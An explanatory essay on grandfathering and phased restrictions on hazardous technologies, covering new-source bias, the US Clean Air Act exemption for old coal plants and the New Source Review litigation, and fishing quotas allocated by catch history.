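# Grandfathering and Phased Restrictions on Hazardous Technologies

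## What grandfathering and phase-outs are, and how they can protect incumbents

Grandfathering means exempting those already active before a cut-off date from a new rule, or giving them rights in proportion to their past activity. A phase-out is a schedule that reduces a permitted activity in steps until it ends. Governments use both when they restrict something that people already own, run or sell, such as power plants, fishing fleets, industrial chemicals, weapons and, most recently, AI systems. Both are kinds of transition relief, which is anything that softens a new rule for those already active, such as an exemption, a delay, compensation or free allowances.

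Some relief is unavoidable because factories take time to rebuild. But relief can also entrench an incumbent (a firm, state or person already using the technology when the rule is introduced), leaving it stronger or longer-lived than it would have been if the same rule had applied to everyone. Where the technology is dangerous, entrenchment defeats the purpose of the restriction.

### Four forms of relief

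The legal scholar Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, sorted the relief in American environmental statutes into extra time and financial help. For entrenchment it matters more how the relief ends, if it ends at all. On that basis there are four forms:

- An open-ended exemption has no closing date. An American who buys a lawnmower can run it for as long as it works, however strict the emission standards for later models become.
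- A dated exemption carries a sunset date, a date written into the rule on which the exemption ends unless someone acts to renew it. US owners of existing underground storage tanks had until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them.
- A falling allowance shrinks in steps. The European Union gives industrial firms free permits to emit carbon dioxide and, as Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* describes, began withdrawing them gradually in 2026 as it phased in a carbon levy on imports.
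- A permanent right based on past use never shrinks. When Congress made the Sabinoso region of New Mexico a wilderness area in 2009, it let established grazing continue there, which benefited twelve permit holders with up to 1,700 cattle a year.

Unlike a permanent right, an open-ended exemption usually attaches to a piece of equipment and ends when that equipment is retired.

Some exemptions end on an event instead of a date. Berkeley, California, requires energy and water upgrades in existing homes only when the owner sells or substantially renovates. Huber points out that the owner controls this trigger and can put it off indefinitely. The US Clean Air Act's exemption for old coal plants had the same structure. A fixed date is harder to avoid, though firms will lobby for a late one, and enforcement can still fail. Owners who kept substandard storage tanks in operation after the 1998 deadline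 risked fines of up to $11,000 a day, yet Congress's audit office estimated in 2001 that over a quarter of tanks were out of compliance.

### Why legislatures grant it

One reason for grandfathering is that firms rely on existing rules. A firm that built its factory to the standards of the day has a plausible complaint if the government later requires it to meet new ones. Another reason is that putting pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than fitting them to an old one.

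Legislators also exempt existing equipment to win its owners' consent. In late 1964 California began telling drivers that their used cars would need emission-control retrofits the following year. After many complaints, lawmakers withdrew the requirement within months. Existing owners know that a rule will affect them and can organise against it. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) observes that most future buyers of new equipment do not yet know they will be affected, so a legislature meets less resistance when it puts the burden on "unbuilt factories". Environmental groups have often accepted this because they preferred some progress to none. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of the practice across many resources, concluded that it weakens the incentive to clean up ahead of regulation but can be the only way to get the parties to negotiate.

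Legislatures do sometimes refuse. The US Superfund law of 1980 made firms pay to clean up waste sites even where the dumping had been legal at the time. Huber connects that severity to the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, shortly before the law passed. Without a disaster in the headlines, relief is the normal result. (Whether the reasons for it are good ones is a separate matter from whether they win votes.)

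### New-source bias

Stavins studies what he calls vintage-differentiated regulation, in which standards depend on when a unit entered service and are stricter for newer units. Grandfathering is the most common case. Its best-known side effect is new-source bias, the incentive to keep old equipment running because only new equipment must meet the strict standard.

His model starts from an ordinary decision about when to scrap a machine. A machine costs $M$ to buy, earns net revenue $NR$ a year, and needs maintenance $C(t)$ that grows with its age $t$. With interest rate $r$ and a working life of $T$ years, competition brings firms into the market until a new machine just pays for itself:

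$$\int_0^T [NR - C(t)]\,e^{-rt}\,dt = M$$

Owners scrap a machine at the age $T$ when its maintenance cost has risen to equal its revenue, $C(T) = NR$. If the government requires controls on new machines only, the cost of a new machine, $M$, rises, so buying one is worthwhile only if $NR$ rises too. Owners of old machines earn that higher revenue without paying for the controls, and maintenance costs take longer to reach it. $T$ therefore rises, and so does the average age of machines in service.

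An invented example shows what this can do to pollution. An old plant costs 40 per unit of output to keep running and emits 10. A new plant costs 35, construction included, and emits 7. With controls, the new plant costs 45 and emits 1. Retrofitting the old plant would raise its cost to 52. The plant that is cheapest under the rules supplies the market.

| Rule | Plant that runs | Cost per unit | Emissions per unit |
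|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | New, without controls | 35 | 7 |
| Controls on new plants only | Old, exempt | 40 | 10 |
| Controls on all plants | New, with controls | 45 | 1 |

With these numbers, the exemption produces more pollution than no regulation would, because the controls cost the new plant 10, more than its initial cost advantage of 5. Had the controls cost 4, the new plant would still have replaced the old one and the exemption would have done no harm.

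The exemption's effect also changes over time, because old plants eventually wear out. Suppose rising upkeep adds 1 a year to the old plant's cost. After five years its cost reaches 45 and the controlled plant replaces it. By then the exemption has added 15 units of pollution compared with no rule (3 a year for five years). The controlled plant emits 6 units a year less than an uncontrolled one, so it offsets the added pollution in two and a half years. If upkeep adds only 0.1 a year, the old plant runs for fifty years, and offsetting the added pollution takes another twenty-five.

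For cars, which wear out relatively quickly, the perverse effect on emissions was small and temporary. Stavins reports estimates by the economist Howard Gruenspecht that the stricter US standards for 1981 cars reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years, as drivers held on to older cars. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbons by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbons were 15% below. Stavins expects a worse effect for power plants and buildings, which deteriorate slowly, though he calls the outcome in any given case "ultimately an empirical question". He also cites work by Becker and Henderson, who found that grandfathering raised survival rates among organic chemical plants and kept otherwise unprofitable operations in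 business.

Free allowances under a tradable cap need not create this bias. Every tonne an old plant emits uses up a permit its owner could have sold, so old and new plants face the same price for polluting, however the government first allocated the permits. Stavins therefore prefers a cap to age-based standards. The argument requires that owners keep their permits after closing a plant, since losing them would again give owners a reason to keep old plants running. Newcomers still start at a disadvantage because they must buy permits that incumbents received for free.

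### A permission worth money

In the invented example, the exempt plant has costs of 40 per unit and can charge up to 45 before a newcomer can undercut it. Without any rule, it would have been losing to a rival at 35. The exemption lets a plant that was due for scrapping earn up to 5 per unit.

*What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006) roughly estimates what an exemption from pollution controls is worth to the owner of a coal plant. A full set of controls adds about 25% to the capital cost, raising it from about $600 million to $750 million for a 600-megawatt plant. The exemption is therefore worth at least $150 million, but only for as long as the old plant lasts. This gives the owner a strong incentive to keep repairing the plant and to spend on lawyers and lobbyists to keep its status. Once the price of a business includes the value of such an exemption, later buyers have paid for it and lose money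 if the government withdraws it. Economists call this problem the transitional gains trap.

Incumbents can also gain from a stricter rule if they are exempt from it. If the controls in the example cost 15 instead of 10, the newcomer's cost rises to 50 and the exempt owner's margin can double to 10. Stavins considers this one of the main reasons established firms and their trade associations support tough standards for new sources. A regulator therefore cannot treat industry support for a strict rule as evidence that the rule will constrain the industry.

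### The rush to qualify

An exemption with a cut-off date rewards people who act before that date. In the 2000s, tighter US engine standards applied only to new trucks. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy-truck production in the US and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before one such deadline, and thought that operators might have been buying early to get cheaper engines. For the 2007 standard, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimated that buyers brought forward 31,164 purchases, and that sales fell by a matching amount afterwards. They put the environmental cost at up to $118 million over the lives of the trucks, or about $3,800 a truck at most.

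Early buying looks like the weakest of the four routes, at least for trucks. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) forecasts for the 2007 rule with what had happened by 2022. Early buying had a minimal effect on emissions by then, and the survival of old trucks had a far larger one. The EPA's largest error was to assume that owners would scrap old trucks sooner than they did, and it also underestimated how far those trucks would be driven. The comparison does not establish that the rule caused the old trucks to last.

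The incentive is stronger where the government hands out rights in proportion to past activity, because an incumbent can produce more beforehand to raise its baseline, the past activity used to calculate its allowance. Costello and Grainger show that this overproduction can leave the environment worse off than no regulation would.

### Lobbying for renewal

A sunset date ends an exemption only if nobody gets the date postponed, and the people with the most reason to try are those who have been profiting from the exemption. In the invented example, the owner could spend up to 5 per unit of output to keep the exemption and be no worse off than without it.

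*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) offers one explanation of why an exemption should be easier to keep than to obtain. In its model, a firm can operate in sector A or sector B, and moving between them costs $s$. A government policy makes B more profitable than A. While the firm is in A, the most it would pay in political contributions for the policy is the extra profit available in B minus $s$. Once it has moved to B, it would pay up to the extra profit plus $s$, because losing the policy would force it to move back. Its willingness to pay has therefore risen by $2s$. The politician also requires a smaller contribution, because supporting a firm already in B wastes less than inducing it to move there. In some cases, then, a firm that would not have paid enough to obtain the policy will pay enough to keep it.

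The model concerns subsidies and tariffs, but it also applies to any exempt firm that spends money because it is exempt, for instance by refurbishing an old plant. Two of its conditions help in judging real cases. The effect grows with the investment that the firm cannot recover, and vanishes when $s$ is zero. It also depends on the firm being the only one that lobbies. Coate and Morris acknowledge that the wasteful policy would not survive if the citizens who bear the cost could organise and make a counter-offer.

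Europe's free carbon permits are an example of this pressure. DW reports that they began as a temporary measure, and two decades later they still cover around 90% of industrial emissions, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying the end of free permits from 2034 to 2038 for the sectors under the import levy. Eurometal's *Industry, NGOs, MEPs unconvinced by ETS proposals on CBAM tax* reports that the fertiliser lobby called even that insufficient. The cement lobby, though, reiterated its support for the phase-out, on condition that the protection against untaxed imports is watertight. Some incumbents will give up an exemption in return for another form of protection.

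### Three tests for entrenchment

Long survival alone does not prove entrenchment, since old equipment may last because fuel is cheap or demand is high. Three questions help to separate the cases:

1. Did the relief outlast its expected term? This needs some record of what legislators expected at the start: a sunset date, a schedule, or at least a stated assumption about when the old equipment would retire.
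2. Did exempt assets last longer, or run more, than they would have under one rule for all? Since nobody observes that alternative directly, the best evidence compares exempt units with similar ones that faced the stricter standard.
3. Did newcomers face a higher barrier than incumbents? The measure is the cost that a new entrant must bear and an exempt rival need not, which in the invented example is 10 per unit.

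A case can meet one test and fail another. Free permits under a tradable cap may continue for decades after they were meant to end and put newcomers at a disadvantage, without keeping any old plant open. An exemption may expire on schedule after incumbents have used the protected years to secure their market.

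## Old coal plants under the US Clean Air Act

American coal plants are a good case for these tests because utilities have reported each boiler's age, fuel and pollution controls to the federal government since 1985, and legislators stated on the record when they expected the old plants to close. The Clean Air Act set national emission limits for new plants and left most regulation of existing plants to the states. The exemption from the national limits had no expiration date, but Congress expected it to end when a plant wore out, or sooner if the owner rebuilt the plant.

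### Strict limits for new plants only

Sulfur dioxide harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Under the 1970 law, a large boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat from its coal. Owners could meet that limit by buying low-sulfur coal. Under the 1977 amendments, large new power-plant boilers also had to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide their fuel would otherwise have released, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a unit that cleans the exhaust gas. The amendments created New Source Review, a permit process for anyone building a plant or substantially modifying an old one.

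*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of compliance costs. Installing a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million. Pollution controls made up 20% to 27% of a regulated plant's capital costs and 23% to 31% of its yearly generating costs. Between 2002 and 2014, the permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average. Exempt plants avoided most of this expense and delay, so newcomers faced a higher barrier than incumbents.

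Congress intended the states to control pollution from old plants. The states had to bring their air up to national quality standards, and they could order an existing plant to clean up or close. In *Struggling for Context*, the law professor Oren (2016) explains why new plants also had to meet a national limit. Nixon administration officials had warned that firms would otherwise build new factories in regions with clean air, where states had little reason to demand controls. A uniform standard removed that incentive. The argument did not apply to existing plants because they could not move.

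Legislators also expected the old plants to close soon, because they thought a coal plant ordinarily lasted about 30 years. At a hearing on New Source Review, Senator Howard Baker said that most of the 200 coal plants then over twenty years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". But Bialek and colleagues calculate that over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, when the youngest was about 40 years old.

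### When a repair becomes a modification

An owner could rebuild an old plant piece by piece without formally replacing it. Congress therefore ended the exemption for any plant that underwent a "modification", which the statute defines as a physical or operational change that increases the amount of any pollutant emitted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write a workable rule from this definition, and two of its choices caused decades of litigation.

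The first concerned repairs. In 1975 the agency excluded maintenance, repair and replacement that it judged "routine" for the type of plant. The exclusion mattered more once refurbishment technology improved. By the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), utilities could restore an ageing plant well enough to keep it in regular operation, which was cheaper than building a new one with controls.

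The second choice was how to measure an increase in emissions. For the 1970 standards, the EPA counted a change as a modification if it raised a plant's hourly emissions, but in 1980 it decided to use annual emissions for New Source Review. A worn-out boiler might emit 1,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide an hour and run for 5,000 hours a year. After a refit, it emits the same amount per hour but is reliable enough to run for 7,000 hours. Its annual emissions have risen by 40%, so the owner needs a permit and a scrubber under the annual test but not under the hourly one. Most life-extension work has this effect, so an hourly test would have left the exemption almost intact.

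The first major case against a power company came in 1988, when the EPA ruled that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine. A court agreed in 1990. In 1992 the EPA softened the rule to let utilities make a plant more efficient without triggering review, even if emissions rose because of the improved efficiency or growing demand.

### The enforcement suits and the Duke Energy case

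Serious enforcement began only in November 1999, when the Department of Justice sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. In the dispute, as described in Bushnell and Wolfram's *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), the government wanted the plants to install modern controls or close, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 for each day of violation. The utilities said that the EPA was retroactively redefining ordinary upkeep, such as replacing steam tubes and turbine blades. The EPA answered that the projects had extended the plants' lives and that the rule had always covered such work.

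A rule that ends a plant's exemption when the owner improves it discourages improvements, and the utilities had one good example of this. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have reduced the plant's fuel use and breakdowns. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. To avoid New Source Review, the company agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

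Under President George W. Bush, the EPA tried to settle the matter in the industry's favour. Its 2003 rule treated equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital costs in a year. Bushnell and Wolfram thought this threshold was so high that it practically removed the risk of having to retrofit. The federal appeals court in Washington later struck the rule down.

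Duke Energy had meanwhile challenged the annual test. It ran 30 coal units in the Carolinas that had entered service between 1940 and 1975. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* recounts that by the late 1980s many of the older units were often or always out of service, and that a company representative told state regulators that utilities had historically scrapped units in that condition. Duke instead replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes between 1988 and 2000, in many cases at several times the original cost of the whole unit. The refits left hourly emissions unchanged, but the company planned to run the units longer each day.

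Duke argued that the statute gave "modification" one meaning for both programmes, so the EPA had to use the hourly test for both. The Fourth Circuit appeals court ruled for the company in *United States v. Duke Energy Corp* (Motz, 2005). Environmental groups, not the government, asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in April 2007 the Court reversed the ruling. It held that the statute's wording allowed either way of measuring an increase and that the EPA could choose a different one for each programme. The decision left the annual test in place, nearly thirty years after Congress had created New Source Review.

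### How much longer the exempt boilers ran

The raw figures are mixed. Exempt boilers ran for fewer hours than regulated ones and retired more often, as expected of older, smaller machines. But boilers that entered service between 1983 and 1992, most of them regulated, were slightly less likely to survive until 2014 than the older, largely exempt boilers of the decade before. Isolating the effect of the exemption requires comparing boilers that are otherwise alike.

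*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper, uses regressions that account for each state's sulfur rules. It estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. These figures imply a yearly retirement chance of about 1.6% with the exemption and 4% without it. If those rates held constant, half of a group of boilers would have retired after 17 years without the exemption and after 43 years with it.

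The working paper covers 1,238 boilers at 429 plants and sets out how the effects combine. If $N$ exempt boilers each run $h$ hours a year, $H$ hours in all, the extra pollution is roughly

$$\Delta E = (\beta_{\text{hours}}\,N + \beta_{\text{surv}}\,h)(e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}) + \beta_{\text{emit}}\,H$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the hourly emissions of exempt and regulated boilers, $\beta_{\text{hours}}$ is the extra running time per exempt boiler, $\beta_{\text{surv}}$ is the number of additional boilers still in service, and $\beta_{\text{emit}}$ is the extra pollution per hour from running without the required controls. The harm from longer life and heavier use is proportional to the difference in hourly emissions between old and new boilers. When a state requires its old boilers to burn cleaner coal, both this difference and the old boilers' cost advantage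 shrink. Consistent with this, the working paper found weaker effects in states with strict sulfur limits.

The main weakness of the method is that exemption is closely tied to age, so their effects are hard to separate. To do so, Bialek and colleagues rely partly on boilers of similar age that had different status because the rules applied to smaller industrial boilers later than to large utility ones. They also classify each boiler by its original status, because owners who gave up the exemption to upgrade were probably those with the best plants. They expect any remaining bias to make their estimate of the effect on survival too low, since newer boilers were more efficient and should have lasted longer.

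Their estimate of the damage is much less certain. The published version puts the harm from the additional sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, whereas the working paper estimated $65 billion for 1998 alone. The effects on retirement and running time were smaller in the working paper, at 1.5 points and about 800 hours. All of these effects have the same direction in both versions.

*Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) measures the effect of the threat of losing the exemption, so its findings do not contradict this, though they seem to at first. Exempt plants invested less when enforcement tightened, with no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs. The paper's 2006 draft explains that plants that already had scrubbers faced little risk from the lawsuits, so they served as a control group for plants without them. The result suggests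 that the suits deterred refurbishment, as one would expect from the Detroit Edison case, without the loss of fuel efficiency that the industry had predicted. It does not show how long the plants would have lasted without the exemption.

The draft offers only suggestive evidence on that question. Plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than others, which on its own looks like evidence against new-source bias. But they were much less likely to retire when the surrounding areas were strict too. Bushnell and Wolfram attribute this to the exemption, since the owner of such a plant had nowhere nearby to build a cheap replacement.

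In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled a boiler owner's decisions and fitted the model to data on about 1,800 fossil-fuel boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of them were exempt from the 1970 standards. In the model, the owner decides each year how hard to run the boiler, whether to buy low-sulfur coal, whether to add a scrubber, and whether to scrap the boiler for a new one that burns coal or another fuel. The standards are represented as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel, which owners of exempt boilers do not pay. An owner who replaces an exempt boiler loses the exemption.

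Heutel then changed the rules in the model:

- With the exemption abolished in 1985, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions were 60% lower than with the exemption in place.
- With the exemption kept and the tax on new boilers raised by 10%, owners scrapped fewer old boilers, as the theory of new-source bias predicts. Emissions nevertheless fell by 10% over the decade.

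The second result can be explained by which replacements owners cancelled. Almost all were new coal boilers, while owners kept replacing old boilers with gas and oil units, which emit far less sulfur, at nearly the same rate. Without this difference, keeping old boilers would be expected to increase pollution.

Heutel's work therefore shows that a stricter standard for new plants can reduce pollution even when old plants are exempt, but not that the exemption was harmless. The estimated effect of abolishing the exemption also depends on how the model represents the law. When Heutel taxed total emissions instead of emissions per unit of fuel, abolishing the exemption reduced pollution by only about 5%, because owners could run old boilers less. He considers this version less realistic, since the actual standards limited emissions per unit of heat.

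Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different baselines. The exemption appears costly in both Bialek-Gregory and colleagues' estimates and Heutel's main model when compared with one rule for all plants, but the law still reduced pollution compared with having no rule. Heutel cites earlier work by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that the regulations made power plants older on average but that emissions would have risen by 34.6% without them. Timing also matters, because the lawsuits that Bushnell and Wolfram examine came after old plants had begun paying for their pollution through a market in sulfur permits, which left less of an effect to find.

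### The dispute over the law's "tragic flaw"

Legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke argue in their book *Struggling for Air* that the exemption was the Clean Air Act's "tragic flaw". In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, they write that for over four decades it hampered the EPA's work and did lasting harm to public health. In a panel discussion published as *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), Revesz accepted that old and new plants need not meet identical standards, because retrofitting costs more. He was concerned with how large the difference was and whether it had an end date.

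Oren thinks it "almost certainly right" that the exemption prolonged the plants' lives, but he disputes that Congress should have foreseen this in 1970. Utilities were then switching from coal to oil because oil was cheaper, and they expected nuclear power to replace much of the remaining coal. The 1973 oil embargo and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended both trends. Hardly anyone in 1970 had heard of acid rain, and scientists were still arguing about its causes in the 1980s. The scrubber requirement, which gave owners their main reason to keep old plants, came only in 1977, when the House added it to please producers of high-sulfur coal.

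Oren also doubts that Congress could have passed a stricter law or that the EPA would have enforced one. The chairmen of both responsible committees came from West Virginia, a coal state. Lienke cites the Clean Water Act of 1972 as a counterexample because it imposed national limits on existing factories. Oren replies that a federal permit programme for those factories already existed. He adds that the same act required standards for power plants' water intakes, where fish die on the screens, and that the EPA did not issue them until 2004.

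William Bumpers, a lawyer for several coal plants, defended the exemption on the same panel. He said that making every major polluter install controls in 1970 would have been ruinously expensive, and often pointless where the air was already clean. The old plants still had to meet any limits their states imposed to reach the air quality standards. Lienke answered that the states had often failed to impose or enforce such limits. In the few cases where a state sued, the courts gave the plant a later deadline. Many plants met the standards by building taller chimneys, which improved the air nearby but sent the pollution to other states.

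Oren's defence is persuasive for 1970 but weaker for 1977. By then the embargo had pushed utilities back towards coal, and Congress was widening the gap between old and new plants by requiring scrubbers only on new ones. Congress could also have protected against a wrong forecast by setting a sunset date thirty years away. If the old plants were going to close by then anyway, this would have cost their owners almost nothing. The date might not have held, given how readily courts extended other deadlines, but the owners would have had to win an extension in public. Instead, they could keep the exemption by continuing to repair their plants.

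### What eventually constrained the old plants

The rules that constrained the old plants most applied regardless of when a plant was built. In 1990 Congress created a market in sulfur dioxide permits, which covered the largest coal plants from 1995 and the other major ones from 2000. The government gave owners of existing plants free permits based on the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving these permits after closing a plant, so they had no reason to keep one open just for its permits. Stavins's case for a cap depends on this condition. Some owners installed scrubbers and others switched to low-sulfur coal.

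The pressure from permits varied widely with their price. Bialek and colleagues report prices from one cent to $860 a ton in the original market. A later programme, meant to limit pollution that crosses state lines, set its caps so high that permits traded for $1 to $5.

The EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions were harder to meet cheaply. Oren credits them with billions of dollars of investment in pollution controls and a halving of power-plant mercury emissions between 2004 and 2014, although part of that decline must predate the rule. Bumpers said that a scrubber for a 600-megawatt plant cost about $500 million, and that the plant then had to compete with new gas plants burning very cheap fuel. Few owners of small, old plants could justify the expense. In 2016 Bumpers predicted that about 100 of the country's 330 gigawatts of coal capacity would close by 2025. Revesz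 agreed that both the rules and cheap gas were causing closures but said there were serious questions about how much each contributed.

### The exemptions of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the EPA tightened the mercury and air toxics limits. In April 2025 President Trump began granting named coal plants two-year exemptions from the new limits. He relied on section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, which allows a president to exempt a plant if the technology to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (Sowecke and Self, 2025) reports that on July 17 Trump signed four more proclamations granting two-year exemptions from toxic-emission standards across several industries.

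Unlike the exemption from the 1970s, these exemptions have an end date, but it soon mattered much less for coal plants. By March 2026, before the exemptions expired, the EPA had withdrawn the 2024 limits altogether, leaving the 2012 limits in force. Harvard EELP (2026), an environmental law programme, explains the agency's reasoning that where the remaining health risk is low, a stricter standard is "necessary" only if it costs the industry little. Critics told the EPA that this was not the best reading of the statute. If a court agreed and restored the 2024 limits, the presidential exemptions would matter again.

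States must still meet the national air quality standards despite federal leniency of this kind. Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) points out that a state that cannot regulate one group of polluters may therefore have to demand larger cuts from the rest.

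## Fishing quotas given out by catch history

The Clean Air Act exempted particular boilers until they were retired. Fisheries regulators usually give incumbents permanent rights that are based on past catch and can be sold. A limit on the total catch applies to both old and new boats. Fisheries therefore show how free rights affect an industry when nobody is exempt from the restriction.

### Dividing up a limited catch

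A total allowable catch is the most that a regulator lets a whole fleet take from a fish stock in a year. This limit alone starts a race, because each crew tries to land as much as it can before the fleet reaches the limit. An individual transferable quota (ITQ) prevents the race by dividing the limit in advance. Each holder has a fixed percentage of the total and can fish it, lease it or sell it. These programmes, including some that give shares to groups of fishermen, are called catch shares.

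The regulator has to decide who gets the first percentages. The usual method is to look up what each boat landed in certain qualifying years and give it the same proportion of future catches. Suppose three boats used to land 1,000 tonnes a year between them, and the regulator limits the catch to 600 tonnes and later to 400:

| Boat | Yearly landings in qualifying years | Share | Quota at a limit of 600 | Quota at a limit of 400 |
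|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50% | 300 | 200 |
| B | 300 | 30% | 180 | 120 |
| C | 200 | 20% | 120 | 80 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The three incumbents all take the same proportional cut. A newcomer can fish only by buying or leasing quota from one of them.

Lynham (2013), in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, traced the first allocation in 158 large ITQ fisheries set up by 2004. Regulators allocated at least part of the catch by history in 91% of them, and all or nearly all of it in 54%. His table by country lists 154 fisheries that used catch history, which would be 97%. Another 3% relied on auctions and 6% on equal shares, while the rest mixed methods. The details of the formula were often negotiated. South Australia let each rock lobster fisherman choose whichever of several formulas suited him best, then scaled everyone back until the total fitted the limit.

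### Who holds the quota in Iceland

Iceland introduced individual quotas for cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish in 1984. A vessel's share usually equalled its average share of the catch from 1981 to 1983, adjusted upward if it had not been operating normally in those years. The quota went to vessels and so to their owners. Towns that later lost quota to other places argue that they should have received their own, and some crew members object to having to contribute when owners buy more quota. According to Lynham, much of the Icelandic public came to question the system's fairness, apparently more because the owners had paid nothing for their quota than because of how the government had divided it.

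*Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (Anderson, Arnason and Libecap, 2010) reports that 571 companies held Iceland's permanent quota in the 2009–10 season and fished it with fewer than 700 vessels. Most of the companies had a single vessel, and only three held more than 5% of the total quota. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap infer that small firms dominate the industry. That is true of the number of firms, but several hundred one-boat companies could together hold a modest part of the quota. Figures for one season also cannot show how far the number of quota holders or vessels had fallen since 1984.

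### Consolidation and the cost of entry in the United States

The first American programme, for surfclams and ocean quahogs off the mid-Atlantic coast, began in 1990. Holders receive tags that each let them land a set amount of clams. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) examines four US programmes and singles this one out for its large fall in the number of fishermen taking part. Alaska's halibut and sablefish programme, which began in 1995 after 14 years of deliberation, did the most of the four to keep fishing communities involved. Both programmes have tradable quota, so tradability alone does not determine how far a fishery consolidates.

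Red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico has had quotas since 2007. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) puts the lease price of that quota at about 70% of the price of the fish. A newcomer without quota would therefore pay about 70 cents of every dollar he earns to lease it, before paying for fuel or crew. An owner who received quota for free keeps that money. But as with free pollution permits, he could lease the quota to someone else, so he has no reason to keep an inefficient boat running.

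Other programmes tried to limit the advantage. In 1992, regulators gave out half the quota for wreckfish in the south Atlantic in proportion to catches from 1987 to 1990 and split the other half equally among eligible fishermen. They also limited any one holder to 10%. Since 2007, long after the first programmes allocated their shares, federal law has required the councils that design most of these programmes to consider employment and dependence on fishing as well as past catches. The councils must also help newcomers where appropriate, for instance by setting quota aside. Under the law, quota is not private property, although Spiegel and colleagues find that holders often treat it as such.

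### What happened to the fish

The evidence on fish stocks is mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, in which catch shares generally halted the decline of stocks and sometimes reversed it. Lynham cites a smaller sample in which the quantity of fish rose in 60% of catch-share fisheries and kept falling in the other 40%. In 15 North American fisheries, boats threw back fewer fish, but the other ecological indicators did not change on average. Conditions did become steadier from year to year. Spiegel and colleagues likewise report that unwanted catch thrown overboard fell by an average of 31% within five years of a programme starting, while the quantity of living fish changed little.

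None of this evidence measures the effect of giving quota away. A catch-share programme combines a catch limit, individual shares and a method of allocating them, so a comparison with ordinary fisheries measures the combined effect of all three. Because nine in ten programmes used catch history, researchers have few others to compare them with. Lynham warns that it would be extremely difficult to establish the effects of an allocation method.

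In theory, the catch limit protects the fish, and it doesn't matter to the catch who receives the quota first, because boat owners trade it until it reaches those who can use it most profitably. Individual rights can still affect the limit itself. *Property Rights, Regulatory Capture, and Exploitation of Natural Resources* (Costello and Grainger, 2015) found that regulators set more cautious catch limits where firms had strong individual rights, especially for stocks with a history of overfishing. A firm with a permanent share of the catch, whether it was given the share or bought it at auction, gains when the stock grows, so it has a reason to support a lower limit today.

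Free allocation can weaken the catch limit if the regulator promises incumbents more fish than it wants caught. New Zealand introduced quotas in 1986 and based each fisherman's entitlement to inshore fish on his average landings in two years he chose from 1982 to 1984. In some fisheries, the catch needed to fall well below the total of these entitlements. The government chose to buy back quota instead of cutting everyone's, but fishermen asked such high prices that the budget would have covered only 60% of the reductions. Officials then offered a fixed price, threatened compulsory cuts, and imposed some. Lynham cites an assessment that the buy-backs cost more than the reductions were worth.

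### Fishing harder to earn a larger share

Free allocation can also do harm before any limit exists. If boat C in the table above had landed 400 tonnes a year in the qualifying years instead of 200, it would have received a third of the quota rather than a fifth. If all three boats had doubled their landings, their shares would have stayed the same and fewer fish would have been left to divide.

Costello and Grainger model this incentive in two periods. In the first, boats fish without any regulation. In the second, a regulator may introduce quotas. A boat earns profit $\pi$ from its catch $e_0$ in the first period. With no quotas in prospect, the owner stops at the point where another tonne would add nothing to profit. Now suppose the owner expects quotas with probability $\omega$, and expects to receive quota worth $F + \theta e_0$. Here $F$ is a fixed grant and $\theta$ is the value of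 the quota earned by each tonne landed now. If $\delta$ is the value today of a dollar in the second period, the owner fishes until

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial e_0} = -\,\delta\,\omega\,\theta$$

When $\theta$ is positive, the right-hand side is negative, so the owner keeps fishing even when an additional tonne loses money. If each tonne earns quota worth $500, quotas are certain to come, and $\delta$ is 0.9, it is worth landing fish at a loss of up to $450 a tonne.

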